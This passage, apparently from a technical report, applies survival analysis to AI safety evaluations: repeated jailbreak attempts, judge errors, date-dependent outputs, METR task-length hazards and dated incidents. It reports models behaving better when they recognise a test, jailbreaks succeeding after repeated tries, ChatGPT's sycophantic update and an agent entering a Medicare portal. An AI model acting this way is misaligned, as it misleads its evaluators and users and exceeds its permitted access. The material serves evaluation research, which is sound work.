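They also analysed a survey of 827 women and girls in San Francisco for human papillomavirus (HPV), an infection that can clear up. They first assumed a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, then lowered the sensitivity to 0.73 to allow for people who tested negative after an earlier infection. This raised the estimated share ever infected by age 22 from 60% to 79%. An auditor could likewise treat repaired chatbots as failures that the test misses, but a constant sensitivity doesn't allow for repairs accumulating with age.

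### Errors that differ between groups or cluster around the onset

Test errors usually make groups look more alike than they are. In the earlier example, 60% of chatbots with database access and 40% of those without it failed at month 12, which gave a hazard ratio of 1.8. If the test has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98, the corrected ratio is 2.3. In the HPV survey, the estimated hazard for people with a history of another sexually transmitted disease was 38% lower before correction and 50% lower after.

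This holds only if the test is equally accurate in both groups. Suppose the test gives no false alarms, but its sensitivity is 0.9 for chatbots with database access and 0.6 for the rest. Then two thirds of each group have failed, and the whole difference in their results comes from the test's unequal sensitivity. Sal y Rosas and Hughes developed estimators and a two-group test for current status data in which sensitivity and specificity vary between subgroups.

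Errors can also be most common near the onset. An evaluation is more likely to miss a chatbot whose leak rate has just crossed the threshold than one that has leaked heavily for months. McKeown and Jewell simulated a test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 within a fixed time of the onset and no errors outside it. When 60% of units were inside that window, the uncorrected results gave estimates of 23% and 73% failed at the ages when the true figures were 18% and 75%. Correcting as if the error rates were constant gave much worse estimates, 6% and 88%.

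The remedy is to simulate data from a provisional curve with the assumed errors, measure the resulting bias and subtract it. This changed the estimates to 18% and 78%. But the analyst needs to know the width of the window, which may be harder to find out in practice than a single error rate.

### Behaviour that appears in only some replies

Because language models answer with some randomness, a test's sensitivity depends on how many runs it includes. If a failure appears in 1% of independent runs, the chance that 100 runs all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the test's sensitivity to that failure is 63%. The same 100 runs would miss a failure with a 5% rate less than 1% of the time, and one with a 0.1% rate 90% of the time. Sensitivity therefore depends on both the test and the failure. When a failure's rate varies between deployments, 100 runs miss it more often than they would if every deployment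 had the average rate.

Changing the pass mark reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both takes more runs. Suppose the threshold is again a leak in more than 1% of replies, and the auditor fails any chatbot that leaks at least once in 100 runs. A chatbot that leaks in 0.5% of its replies meets the standard but fails this test 39% of the time. If the auditor instead fails only chatbots that leak at least twice, this chatbot fails 9% of the time, but one just over the 1% threshold passes 74% of the time.

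Repeated runs must also be able to differ. With greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token, so a repeated prompt gets the same reply, apart from technical variation. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. None of the models gave a harmful response with greedy decoding. The researchers then followed the most probable alternative continuations of each reply and added up the probability of those that an automatic evaluator labelled harmful. The total was 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.211 for Mistral-7B, about 50 times as high.

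The method drops unlikely continuations, some of which could also be harmful, and depends on the evaluator's labels. Even so, the two models had identical scores on the greedy test. If a prompt has a 21% chance of a harmful reply, ten ordinary samples would include at least one harmful reply 91% of the time, but repeated greedy runs would never produce one if the greedy reply is a refusal.

### Experiments that count attempts until the first failure

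In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) measured how sensitivity grows with repetition. He sent 60 harmful prompts, 20 from each of three categories, to three small models, and repeated each prompt word for word until the model at least partly complied or he had tried ten times. He measured time as the number of tries.

| Model | Prompts that survived five tries | Prompts that survived ten tries | Median tries to success, where there was one |
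|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 92% | 90% | 2 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 97% | 93% | 6 |

Five tries per prompt would have missed five of the 31 prompts that worked on Phi-3 Mini within ten tries, and two of the four that worked on Qwen. The Qwen counts are tiny, and a log-rank test, the standard comparison of survival curves, showed no significant difference between Qwen and Llama overall. Phi-3 Mini was clearly weaker than both.

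Topol describes Phi-3 Mini's hazard as falling over the ten tries and suggests that such a model may suit brief, monitored interactions. But the model's weights didn't change between tries, and the hazard would also fall if the prompts that work easily succeed first.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared shallow and deep testing on the same set of about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. The shallow test took three responses per prompt at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. The deep test sampled each prompt repeatedly at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Models with similar scores on the shallow test could have substantially different failure rates on the deep one. This is plausible because three independent responses would miss a behaviour that occurs 5% of the time in 86% of cases, and three nearly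 identical responses would miss it more often.

Broadwater measures time in number of responses and treats each response as an independent trial with a fixed failure probability, so he assumes no ageing. He also counts gibberish as a failure, so a higher temperature could raise a model's failure rate without making it more likely to help with anything harmful.

Davidov and colleagues also measure time in responses, but they predict how many responses to a new prompt it will take to get an unsafe one. Their main experiment used 99,442 sentence openings as prompts and about 30 million completions by Llama 3.2 1B. An automatic classifier labelled each completion as toxic or not. They used half of the prompts, with 500 completions each, to train a second model to predict how many completions it takes to get a toxic one, and another fifth of the prompts to calibrate that model. The method gives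 a lower bound on this number for each new prompt, set so that it should hold for 90% of prompts.

Davidov and colleagues set each prompt's sampling limit from the prompt alone, before seeing any responses. If they had kept sampling whenever the responses began to look worse, the limit would have depended on the failure time. Their guarantee holds even if a prompt's successive responses depend on one another, but it assumes the prompts are independent draws from one distribution.

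With m calibration prompts, and except with probability δ, the share of new prompts that respect their bounds is at least

90% − √((2γ² + 5) log(1/δ)/m).

Here γ is the largest weight one prompt can have. It is at most the cap on responses per prompt divided by the average budget per prompt, or 1 if that ratio is below 1. With about 19,900 calibration prompts and δ = 5%, the guarantee is 87% if the cap equals the average budget and 72% if the cap is ten times the average budget. In the experiment, coverage stayed near 90% at every budget. This coverage is an average over all prompts, so a user who selects the prompts with the highest bounds can't assume that the bounds will hold for 90% of them. The figures also assume that the classifier's labels are correct.

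For agents that act through tools, an attempt can be a whole conversation. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) covers 44 harmful tasks in four versions each, or 176 prompts. An automated attacker tried up to ten strategies per prompt, with up to ten turns per strategy. Time is measured by the number of strategies tried. On a scale of how much of the harmful task the agent carries out, Qwen3-Next scored 35.1 after a single request, 67.8 with up to five strategies and 72.7 with up to ten. A single request therefore elicited about half as much illicit assistance as up to ten strategies did.

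Talokar and colleagues summarised each agent by adding up the share of prompts that had succeeded after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. If half of the prompts succeed at the first strategy and no more do later, the total is 5. If the same half succeed only at the tenth, the total is 0.5, although the final success rate is 50% in both cases. They also compared attacks in different languages using a Cox proportional-hazards regression, with a separate baseline hazard for each harmful task so that differences in task difficulty didn't distort the comparison. Attacks in languages with less training data did not consistently succeed more often.

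### Attempts are not months

A hazard measured over repeated attempts doesn't show how the risk of failure changes over months of deployment. If the weights, settings and surrounding system stayed the same, Phi-3 Mini's 57% survival after five attempts would be the same in its first week as in its second year.

The experiments are more useful for estimating sensitivity. If 10% of failing deployments survive 50 attempts, a 50-attempt evaluation has a sensitivity of 90% for failures of that kind, and the auditor can use this figure in the correction formula. The estimate has to come from similar systems and the same kind of attempt, so the auditor can't use results from Topol's small models for a large commercial chatbot with filters.

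### Mistakes by the judge

At these volumes, another language model, known as the judge, usually assesses whether each reply is harmful. Topol checked his judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, against human labels on 749 cases. Its labels matched the human ones in 76.5% of cases and differed in 17.1%. It placed the other 6.4% in a low-risk category, which Topol counted as inconclusive. A second candidate, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, did slightly worse.

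The correction formula needs separate rates for false alarms and misses, so an overall disagreement rate of 17% isn't enough. Topol's results suggest that false alarms were rare, at least for Qwen. Only four of Qwen's 60 prompts produced a reply that the judge counted as a jailbreak within ten tries. Even if all four were false alarms, the judge would have wrongly flagged about 0.7% of Qwen's replies. If most of the disagreements were misses, the true survival figures would be lower than those in the table. The judge's accuracy may also differ between models, since they refuse and comply in different ways.

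False alarms matter much more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and these mistakes are independent, a system that gives only harmless replies has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in ten tries. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 replies for each combination of a harmful request and one of 18 known jailbreak templates. For three of the four models, every request produced at least one reply that the judge labelled harmful. With 1,800 replies per request, a judge with a false alarm rate of only 0.2% would flag 97% of requests even if every reply were harmless. That doesn't mean the judge was wrong in their experiment, but a score that counts a request as successful after one harmful reply is very sensitive to rare mistakes.

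More attempts therefore raise the sensitivity but lower the specificity. The judge usually flags few replies, so having a person check each one would remove most of the false alarms with little work. Misses take more work to find, because they could be anywhere among the many replies that the judge accepted.

### The date in the system prompt

An unchanged chatbot can get different results from the same test on different days, because many models' chat templates (the code that formats each request) insert the current date into the system prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measured this effect on six open models and four benchmarks, using greedy decoding and changing only the date.

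Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3%. Most of the changes cancelled out, so overall accuracy typically moved by only 2.3 percentage points.

The effect on stored attacks was larger. Zahran and colleagues took 786 jailbreak prompts that had worked on Llama 3.2 3B with the date set to 26 April 2026. When they reran the prompts with the same date, every response matched the original character for character. When they changed the date to each of eight other plausible dates, chosen at random, between 15% and 32% of the prompts stopped working. More than half failed on at least one of these dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight.

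An auditor who saves successful attacks and reruns them three months later might find that nearly a third no longer work, and could easily mistake this for a repair even though the vendor had changed nothing. But Zahran and colleagues repeated only attacks that had worked, so the measured success rate could only stay the same or fall. Attacks that failed on 26 April may work on other dates, and the experiment doesn't show that the overall success rate falls. On a separate set of safe prompts, no plausible date significantly changed how often any model refused. A status based on the failure rate over many prompts should therefore be steadier than one based on a single saved attack.

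The date can also affect the graders. Zahran and colleagues tested monitors that use a model's internal activations to detect harmful prompts. The monitors missed 2.4% of harmful prompts on the date used to set them up, and 3.7% to 4.4% on the plausible dates that changed the model's outputs most. They also had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of answers that differed only because of the date, showing each pair in both orders. It chose the same answer both times for 61% to 73% of the pairs.

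In one study of eleven widely used evaluation packages and leaderboards, none fixed the date given to the model by default. The study recommends fixing the date, logging it and reporting it with the result, so that repeated runs are comparable. But a deployed chatbot keeps receiving the current date, so a test with the date set to 26 April shows only how it behaves on that day. Running the same prompts with several dates would show whether the result depends on the date chosen.

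### Tests that become less sensitive over time

A test can also lose sensitivity because models change in response to it. Once its prompts are public, they may enter the training data of later versions. A vendor might then remove the failure on those exact prompts while customers still encounter it with slightly different wording. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, can also make a test less sensitive. If a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, the evaluation will miss failures that occur in ordinary use, and it will miss more of them as later versions get better at telling the difference.

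Suppose a vendor launches a group of chatbots together and their true hazard is a constant 5% a month. The auditor evaluates a fresh random sample at each age, and the test never raises a false alarm. Updates reduce its sensitivity from 0.9 at month 3 to 0.6 at month 12:

| Age | True share failed | Sensitivity | Share that fails the test | Apparent monthly hazard since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
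| 3 months | 14% | 0.9 | 13% | 4.5% |
| 6 months | 26% | 0.8 | 21% | 3.3% |
| 9 months | 36% | 0.7 | 25% | 2.0% |
| 12 months | 45% | 0.6 | 27% | 0.8% |

The hazard appears to fall almost to zero by the end of the year, although the chatbots are still failing at the same rate. If the sensitivity had stayed at 0.9, the apparent hazard would have dropped only from 4.5% to 4.2%. An auditor who corrects the month-12 result with the original sensitivity gets 30% instead of 45%.

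The opposite pattern can also occur. Suppose the auditor instead evaluates chatbots of all ages in one week, and only those launched in the past six months use a model trained on the published test. If the test's sensitivity is 0.5 for these and 0.9 for the older ones, the apparent hazard is about 2% a month for the first six months and 8.5% a month between months 6 and 9. The chatbots would seem to start breaking down after six months, but only because the test detects a smaller share of failures in the newer ones.

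To check for training on the test, the auditor can give the same chatbots a second, unpublished set of prompts. In the first example, new prompts with a sensitivity of 0.9 would fail 41% of the chatbots at month 12, while the published ones fail 27%, so the published prompts are about two thirds as sensitive as the new ones. This comparison wouldn't reveal evaluation awareness if the new prompts still look like a test. To detect that, the auditor would need prompts that closely resemble customers' messages, or a sample of real conversations.

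## What task-length experiments show about hidden failure times

The hazard can also appear to fall even when the test is perfect and nothing changes over time, because some deployments are more fragile than others. The fragile ones fail early, so those that haven't failed after a year are mostly robust. Researchers have debated a similar effect in data on AI agents attempting tasks of different lengths. Those data also don't record when each failure happened, but they include repeated trials under the same conditions, which one-off evaluations of deployments lack.

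### Task length in place of evaluation age

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested METR's agents on 170 tasks. These range from picking out the shell script among four file names, which takes a person three seconds, to software projects that take up to 30 hours. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and each run counted as a success or a failure. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, or a researcher's estimate if nobody had a usable time.

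METR's analysis doesn't use the point at which a run went wrong, so task length plays the part of evaluation age, and the share of runs that succeed at length t plays the part of S(t). METR fits the log-logistic curve

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. Apart from weights that limit the influence of large families of similar tasks, the likelihood has the same form as the auditor's. When METR (2026) compared a range of alternative curves, one of them even came from pooling adjacent violators.

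Task-length experiments are only an analogy for deployment, because task length is different from time since launch. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) stresses that they don't measure how long an AI can work independently. Failure is also reversible in these experiments, since an agent can make an early mistake, correct it and still succeed.

Failure times are also easier to recover in these experiments than for a deployed chatbot, because each run leaves a transcript. Kwa and colleagues read 63 transcripts of failed runs. Half of the 32 failures by OpenAI's o1 came from giving up too soon, while 12 of the 31 by an older GPT-4 model came from repeating actions that had already failed. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* records the step at which each agent ends its episode, so it can estimate the hazard at each step directly, using a logistic regression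 with a separate term for each step. METR's curves use only final results, so inferring how the hazard changes during a task requires comparing tasks of different lengths.

### From a constant hazard to a declining one

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord proposes that an agent working on a task has a constant hazard of failure for each minute the task would take a human. This would follow if a task were a chain of subtasks and the agent had to get every one right. Doubling the task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

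Ord judged that this exponential curve, which has one parameter instead of two, fitted about as well as METR's, but he didn't formally compare them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 0.25 times its 50% horizon (15 minutes against 59), instead of the predicted 0.32. Ord considered this difference within the margin of error.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, rather than accumulating errors, and that this effect is stronger in humans. The result persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), particularly because the shape parameter was significantly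 below 1 for every model.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models all attempted largely the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. If something about the mix of tasks pushes the shape parameter below 1, it will probably do so for every model.

The choice of curve is also uncertain. Hamilton's comparison favoured the Weibull for seven models and METR's logistic curve for another seven. The two curves agree in the middle of the data but not at the ends, and Ord notes that the horizon for 99% success is a twentieth of METR's figure under the Weibull. Hamilton also warns that task length and difficulty are hard to separate in these data.

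A few failures on very easy tasks can also change the fitted shape. METR found that if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve could then fall more steeply. In a Weibull fit, failures on tasks of a few seconds look like a very high hazard at the start, which lowers the shape parameter even if the hazard is constant for the rest of the task.

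### How a mixture imitates a decline

Statisticians use the term heterogeneity, or frailty, for differences between units' hazards that the recorded data don't explain. Suppose half of a vendor's chatbots have a constant hazard of 0.02 a month, the other half have a constant hazard of 0.20 a month, and the auditor can't tell which are which.

| Month | Share of all chatbots still sound | Fragile share of those still sound | Pooled hazard per month |
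|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.110 |
| 3 | 75% | 37% | 0.086 |
| 6 | 59% | 25% | 0.066 |
| 12 | 44% | 10% | 0.039 |
| 24 | 31% | 1% | 0.022 |

The pooled hazard falls by almost two thirds in the first year, although each chatbot's own hazard stays constant. The pooled hazard starts at the average of 0.02 and 0.20 and moves towards 0.02 as the fragile chatbots drop out.

A robust chatbot that has lasted a year is exactly as likely to fail in its thirteenth month as it was in its first, and a fragile one that has lasted as long still has an 18% chance of failing in the next month. An auditor who took the decline at face value might mistakenly treat both as proven reliable and stop checking them.

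Tasks can differ in the same way. A footnote in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* had already noted that some tasks may be harder per minute than others, and that averaging over them would make the hazard seem to decline. The paper also notes that humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, compared with the predicted 6%. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, but the human curve also pools people of different ability, while each AI curve describes a single model. This mixing could account for part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6.

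### What a single curve cannot show

Zhao turned this warning into a proof. If β is at most 1, METR's curve is exactly what a mixture of constant hazards would produce. The simplest case is β = 1, where

1/(1 + t/h) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × h e^(−hλ) dλ.

The right-hand side is the average success rate across tasks that each have a constant hazard λ, where λ varies between tasks and follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. An agent with a 60-minute horizon could therefore produce METR's curve even if its failure rate stayed constant within each task and averaged one failure per 60 minutes across tasks.

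The general result uses a model in which a task of length t has a cumulative hazard of Z(t/s)^k, where Z is the task's difficulty, which varies from task to task, and s sets the time scale. The hazard rises during a task if the shape parameter k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1.

Zhao proves that any k of at least β can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β if difficulties are suitably distributed, and that no smaller k can do so under any distribution. The same holds for a Weibull curve and its fitted shape. A fitted shape of 0.6 therefore shows only that k is at least 0.6, so the hazard within tasks may be falling, constant or rising. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't settle which. In one of Zhao's simulations, tasks with a constant hazard produced a fitted Weibull shape of 0.53.

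The result also applies to the 200 chatbots from earlier, whose best-fitting Weibull shape was 0.76. Even if that figure were exact, each chatbot's own hazard could be rising steeply.

However, a single curve can rule out a decline. If β is above 1, meaning the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, k must be above 1 too. Zhao's estimate of β was above 1 for 15 of 32 models in METR's older data, including o3 (1.07) and GPT-5 (1.11), but the paper gives no margin of error for these slopes. The slopes also depend on the assumption that the curve is log-logistic. Hamilton's Weibull shapes, which set only a lower limit on k, were all below 1.

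### What pairs of runs add

Suppose the vendor runs two copies of each chatbot, both with the hazard of their group. Two robust copies both survive 12 months with probability 0.787² = 0.62, and two fragile ones with probability 0.091² = 0.008. Across the two groups, both copies survive in 31% of pairs on average. If all chatbots were alike and each one's hazard fell from 0.11 to 0.039, both copies would survive in 0.44² = 19% of pairs. The vendor needs the pairs to distinguish the two cases, because 44% of single chatbots survive in both.

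The 31% is also the share of single chatbots that survive 24 months. This is no coincidence, because with a constant hazard two copies running for 12 months face the same total risk as one copy running for 24. Zhao's shift result extends this to other shapes. For a task of difficulty Z, two independent runs both succeed with probability

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k),

which is the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. Because this holds for every Z, it also holds for the average over all tasks:

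P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) t).

The stretch factor 2^(1/k) is 2 for a constant hazard, larger for a falling one and smaller for a rising one. Here are four explanations of the same pooled curve for the chatbots:

| Explanation | Pairs in which both copies survive 12 months | Age by which a single chatbot has the same survival |
|---|---|---|
| All chatbots are alike and their hazard falls | 19% | 48 months |
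| Two groups have constant hazards | 31% | 24 months |
| Each chatbot's hazard rises in proportion to its age, and chatbots differ even more | 37% | 17 months |
| Both copies always share the same fate | 44% | 12 months |

METR's repeated runs make this calculation possible for agents. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs of a task, both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, or 54%. Zhao fits METR's curve to the single runs, then keeps its slope and finds how far it must shift to match the success rate for pairs. Measured in doublings of task length, this shift is 1/k, so a shift of less than one doubling indicates a rising hazard.

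An agent's runs on the same task agree far more often than METR's curve alone would suggest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured how often all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result. If the success rate depended only on the agent and the task's length, this would happen for about 60% of agent-task pairs. It happened for 83%, so length leaves out much of what determines whether an agent can do a task.

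### Three assumptions behind the shift

Zhao's method requires runs of the same task to be independent given the task's difficulty. Runs launched together might all fail because of the same server problem, or give nearly identical answers because the model's sampling has little randomness. This extra agreement makes 1/k too small, which makes the hazard appear to rise. To reduce the problem, Zhao also made estimates from pairs of runs in different batches, treating a gap of an hour between start times as the start of a new batch.

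A comparison of pairs within and between batches found no clear sign of extra correlation, but in simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, the test detected it only 5% to 13% of the time. Raising the estimates for the strongest models to 1 would take much more excess correlation, at least 0.26 in METR's newer data and 0.57 in the older data. The comparison also can't rule out causes of correlation that affect every batch.

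The mix of difficulties must also be the same at every task length, including among the tasks that enter the analysis. Only tasks with at least two runs can contribute, so METR would bias the estimate if it reran hard tasks more often when they were long. In two examples Zhao calculated, such selection changed a true value of 1 to 1.14 and 1.73. Comparing young chatbots from one product line with old ones from another would be a similar mistake with deployments.

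Finally, what Zhao calls the prefix assumption holds that a task of t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer one. METR observes each task at only one length, so its data can't test this. The assumption could easily be wrong, because a two-hour task need not begin with anything like a one-hour task. Without it, a k above 1 means only that a task's difficulty for the agent grows more than proportionally with the time the task takes a human.

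*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on the same kinds of generated task at several lengths, for a total of 10,664 runs. Geometric decay in success, which corresponds to a constant hazard per step, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success held up until a critical length and then dropped sharply, so the hazard rose. The comparison included only geometric, threshold and linear curves, none of which describes a steadily falling hazard. The results therefore favour a constant hazard over a rising one but can't rule out a falling one.

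### Estimates from METR's two data sets

Zhao analysed 33 models from TH1.0 and 20 from TH1.1, METR's two public releases. For TH1.1, the newer release, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent replications.

No model's 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1 in any of Zhao's main analyses. The repeated runs therefore provide no evidence that the hazard declines within tasks, but many intervals contain 1, so a decline remains possible.

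Zhao's results point to a rising hazard for some of the strongest models. For the five models in TH1.0 with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, Zhao used pairs from different batches to estimate 1/k at between 0.24 and 0.43, and all five intervals were below 1. At 0.43, two runs both succeed on a task about as often as one run succeeds on a task 35% longer. With a constant hazard, the longer task would have to be twice as long. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the 50% horizon for four successes out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one run, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

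The newer release gives a less consistent picture. The table counts the models with a horizon of at least 100 minutes whose whole interval is below 1, out of those for which Zhao could make an estimate:

| Runs and tasks used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
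| Only tasks with estimated human times | No estimate | 0 of 6 |

Using only some of the tasks widens the intervals, because there is less data, but it also changes the estimates. Across the TH1.1 models that Zhao could analyse, the median of 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only the tasks that had measured times, and 0.98 with only those that had estimated times. The last figure is very close to the value of 1 that a constant hazard would give, although it covers 13 models instead of 20.

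Errors in the human times are one possible explanation. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Zhao shows that if recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones, the estimate of 1/k is too large. This could hide a rising hazard, especially among tasks with estimated times. But if the true times instead scatter around the recorded ones, as might happen when experts assign similar tasks the same round number, the shift is unaffected.

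Another possibility is that tasks with measured times differ from tasks without them, and that their proportions change with length. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of all TH1.1 tasks lack a usable measured time. METR has measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. A pooled analysis therefore compares short tasks that mostly have measured times with long tasks that mostly don't, which can produce a false shift in either direction. Zhao could not establish which explanation is right.

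Part of the shift result holds without the Weibull form. Zhao proves that if the average hazard up to time t never increases with t, the stretch factor must be at least 2 at every length. An interval for 1/k that lies below 1 is therefore evidence against a falling or constant hazard even if the true shape isn't Weibull, provided METR's log-logistic curve is right and the other assumptions hold. Such an interval doesn't show that the hazard rises throughout a task.

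Zhao also checked the statistical model by comparing the shift for two successes with the shift for three. The results differed significantly for 5 of 20 AI models in TH1.1 and 3 of 31 in TH1.0, so the statistical model doesn't describe every agent well. The intervals aren't adjusted for the number of models and analyses tried. METR's curves don't prove a decline, but the evidence for a rise is still tentative.

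### Whether human time measures difficulty

All these analyses assume that an AI's risk of failing a task accumulates over the time a human would take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian tested how well this human time predicts difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their main statistical model gives each AI an ability and each task a difficulty. Average difficulty is a flexible function of human time, and individual tasks and families of tasks can deviate from it. The model also allows an AI's repeated runs on the same task to be correlated.

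Difficulty rose steadily with the time a task takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks left out of the fitting, the model predicted success better than a version of METR's curve by all 12 scores. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for many individual AIs the improvement was within the margin of error.

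If we read the results as survival data, a flat stretch means the hazard almost disappears after two minutes of work and returns after half an hour. It is hard to see why an agent would behave that way. More likely, the suite's 5-minute and 25-minute tasks are about equally hard, and the extra 20 minutes of human time add little that the agent could get wrong. If so, the hazard per minute reflects the choice of tasks as well as the agent.

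This also affects Zhao's estimates, which assume a log-logistic curve. For models of GPT-4's generation, the flat stretch clearly departs from that curve. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with METR's, so the results for those models are less exposed to this problem. But Nguyen and Fithian assume, without testing, that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are accurate.

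### What carries over to deployments

An auditor can apply the same idea by evaluating several matched copies once each. These copies are deployments that share a model, prompts, tools and filters, but each has its own server, memory and customers.

Suppose the vendor has 100 configurations, half of them fragile and half robust as in the earlier example, and runs two copies of each. By month 12, exactly one copy would have failed in about 25 of the pairs, compared with about 49 if all configurations had the same hazard. The auditor could therefore detect that the hazards differ without knowing any onset dates.

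To test whether a configuration's hazard changes with age, the auditor also needs to evaluate single copies at later ages. If each configuration has a constant hazard, the share of pairs in which both copies are sound at month 12 should equal the share of single copies that are sound at month 24. Deployments have an advantage over tasks here, because a chatbot evaluated at 24 months was once 12 months old, so the auditor needs stationarity instead of the prefix assumption.

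The copies must also fail independently once their configuration is fixed. If one update breaks both copies, they will agree even if all configurations have the same hazard, just as a server problem makes METR's runs agree. Using separate servers and customers removes some shared causes, but a newly published jailbreak could still make both copies fail. Such shared failures would lead the auditor to overestimate the differences between configurations and perhaps conclude that the hazard rises with age when it is constant.

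Evaluating one deployment twice cannot replace evaluating two matched copies. METR's agents start each run of a task from the beginning, so every run has a new opportunity to fail, whereas a deployed chatbot has only one onset time, however often it is tested. Repeating a test on the same day helps measure the test's sensitivity, and repeating it a month later may narrow the range of possible onset dates, but neither gives a second draw from the onset distribution. If an auditor treated two same-day tests of one deployment as tests of two copies, the results would nearly always agree, and the shift formula would then imply an extremely steep rise in the hazard.

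## What is known of onset dates in deployed systems

No published study appears to have used one-off evaluations to estimate, in calendar time, when deployed AI models begin to fail. One may exist under a different name, since software engineers tend to call the subject "drift" or "regression", or a company may have done the work privately. The data would be hard to assemble. Pan and colleagues point out that no field repository yet records each failure together with how much the system was used and its software version, tools and memory.

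The available evidence consists of a few incidents that companies later dated from their own records, some comparisons between versions of a model, and collections of incident reports.

### Incidents with dates

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT too eager to please. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three faults in the systems that serve its Claude models. The third case is an OpenAI agent that got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates for this case are less certain because they come from press accounts of what OpenAI and the Australian government said.

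| Failure | Change that caused it | First known effect | Detection | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flatters users | 24–25 April 2025 | Not dated | 27 April | 29 April, in detail on 2 May |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 5 August | Between late August and 4 September | 17 September |
| Claude inserts stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 25 August | By 2 September | 17 September |
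| Claude drops the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Not dated | By 4 September | 17 September |
| Agent enters the Medicare portal | Unknown | 18 June 2026 | Mid-August | 10 September to the agency, 23 September to the public |

In the first four rows, the company identified the change that caused the failure, so the date of that change is the onset. For the Medicare agent, only the date of the act is known.

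### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates the company's first public statement to 29 April.

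An outside auditor who tested ChatGPT for sycophancy on 26 April would have learned only that the failure began sometime since GPT-4o's launch the previous May. OpenAI could date the onset much more precisely because it knew when it had released each update, and because the previous version gave more balanced replies.

By 1 May the model would have passed the same test. An auditor who assumed that failures are irreversible would have concluded from that pass that the model had never failed, even though a failure had just ended. The failure lasted about five days, so an evaluation on a random day that year had roughly a 1.4% chance of detecting it.

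The evaluation would also have needed to measure sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations did. The model's results on standard tests generally looked good, although some expert testers felt that it was slightly off. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of ratings to the model's training, so the model would tend to do well in the trial.

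Because of the trial, the failure also had no single onset date. It began earlier for the few people who were already using the new version before 24 April.

### One fault with several onset dates

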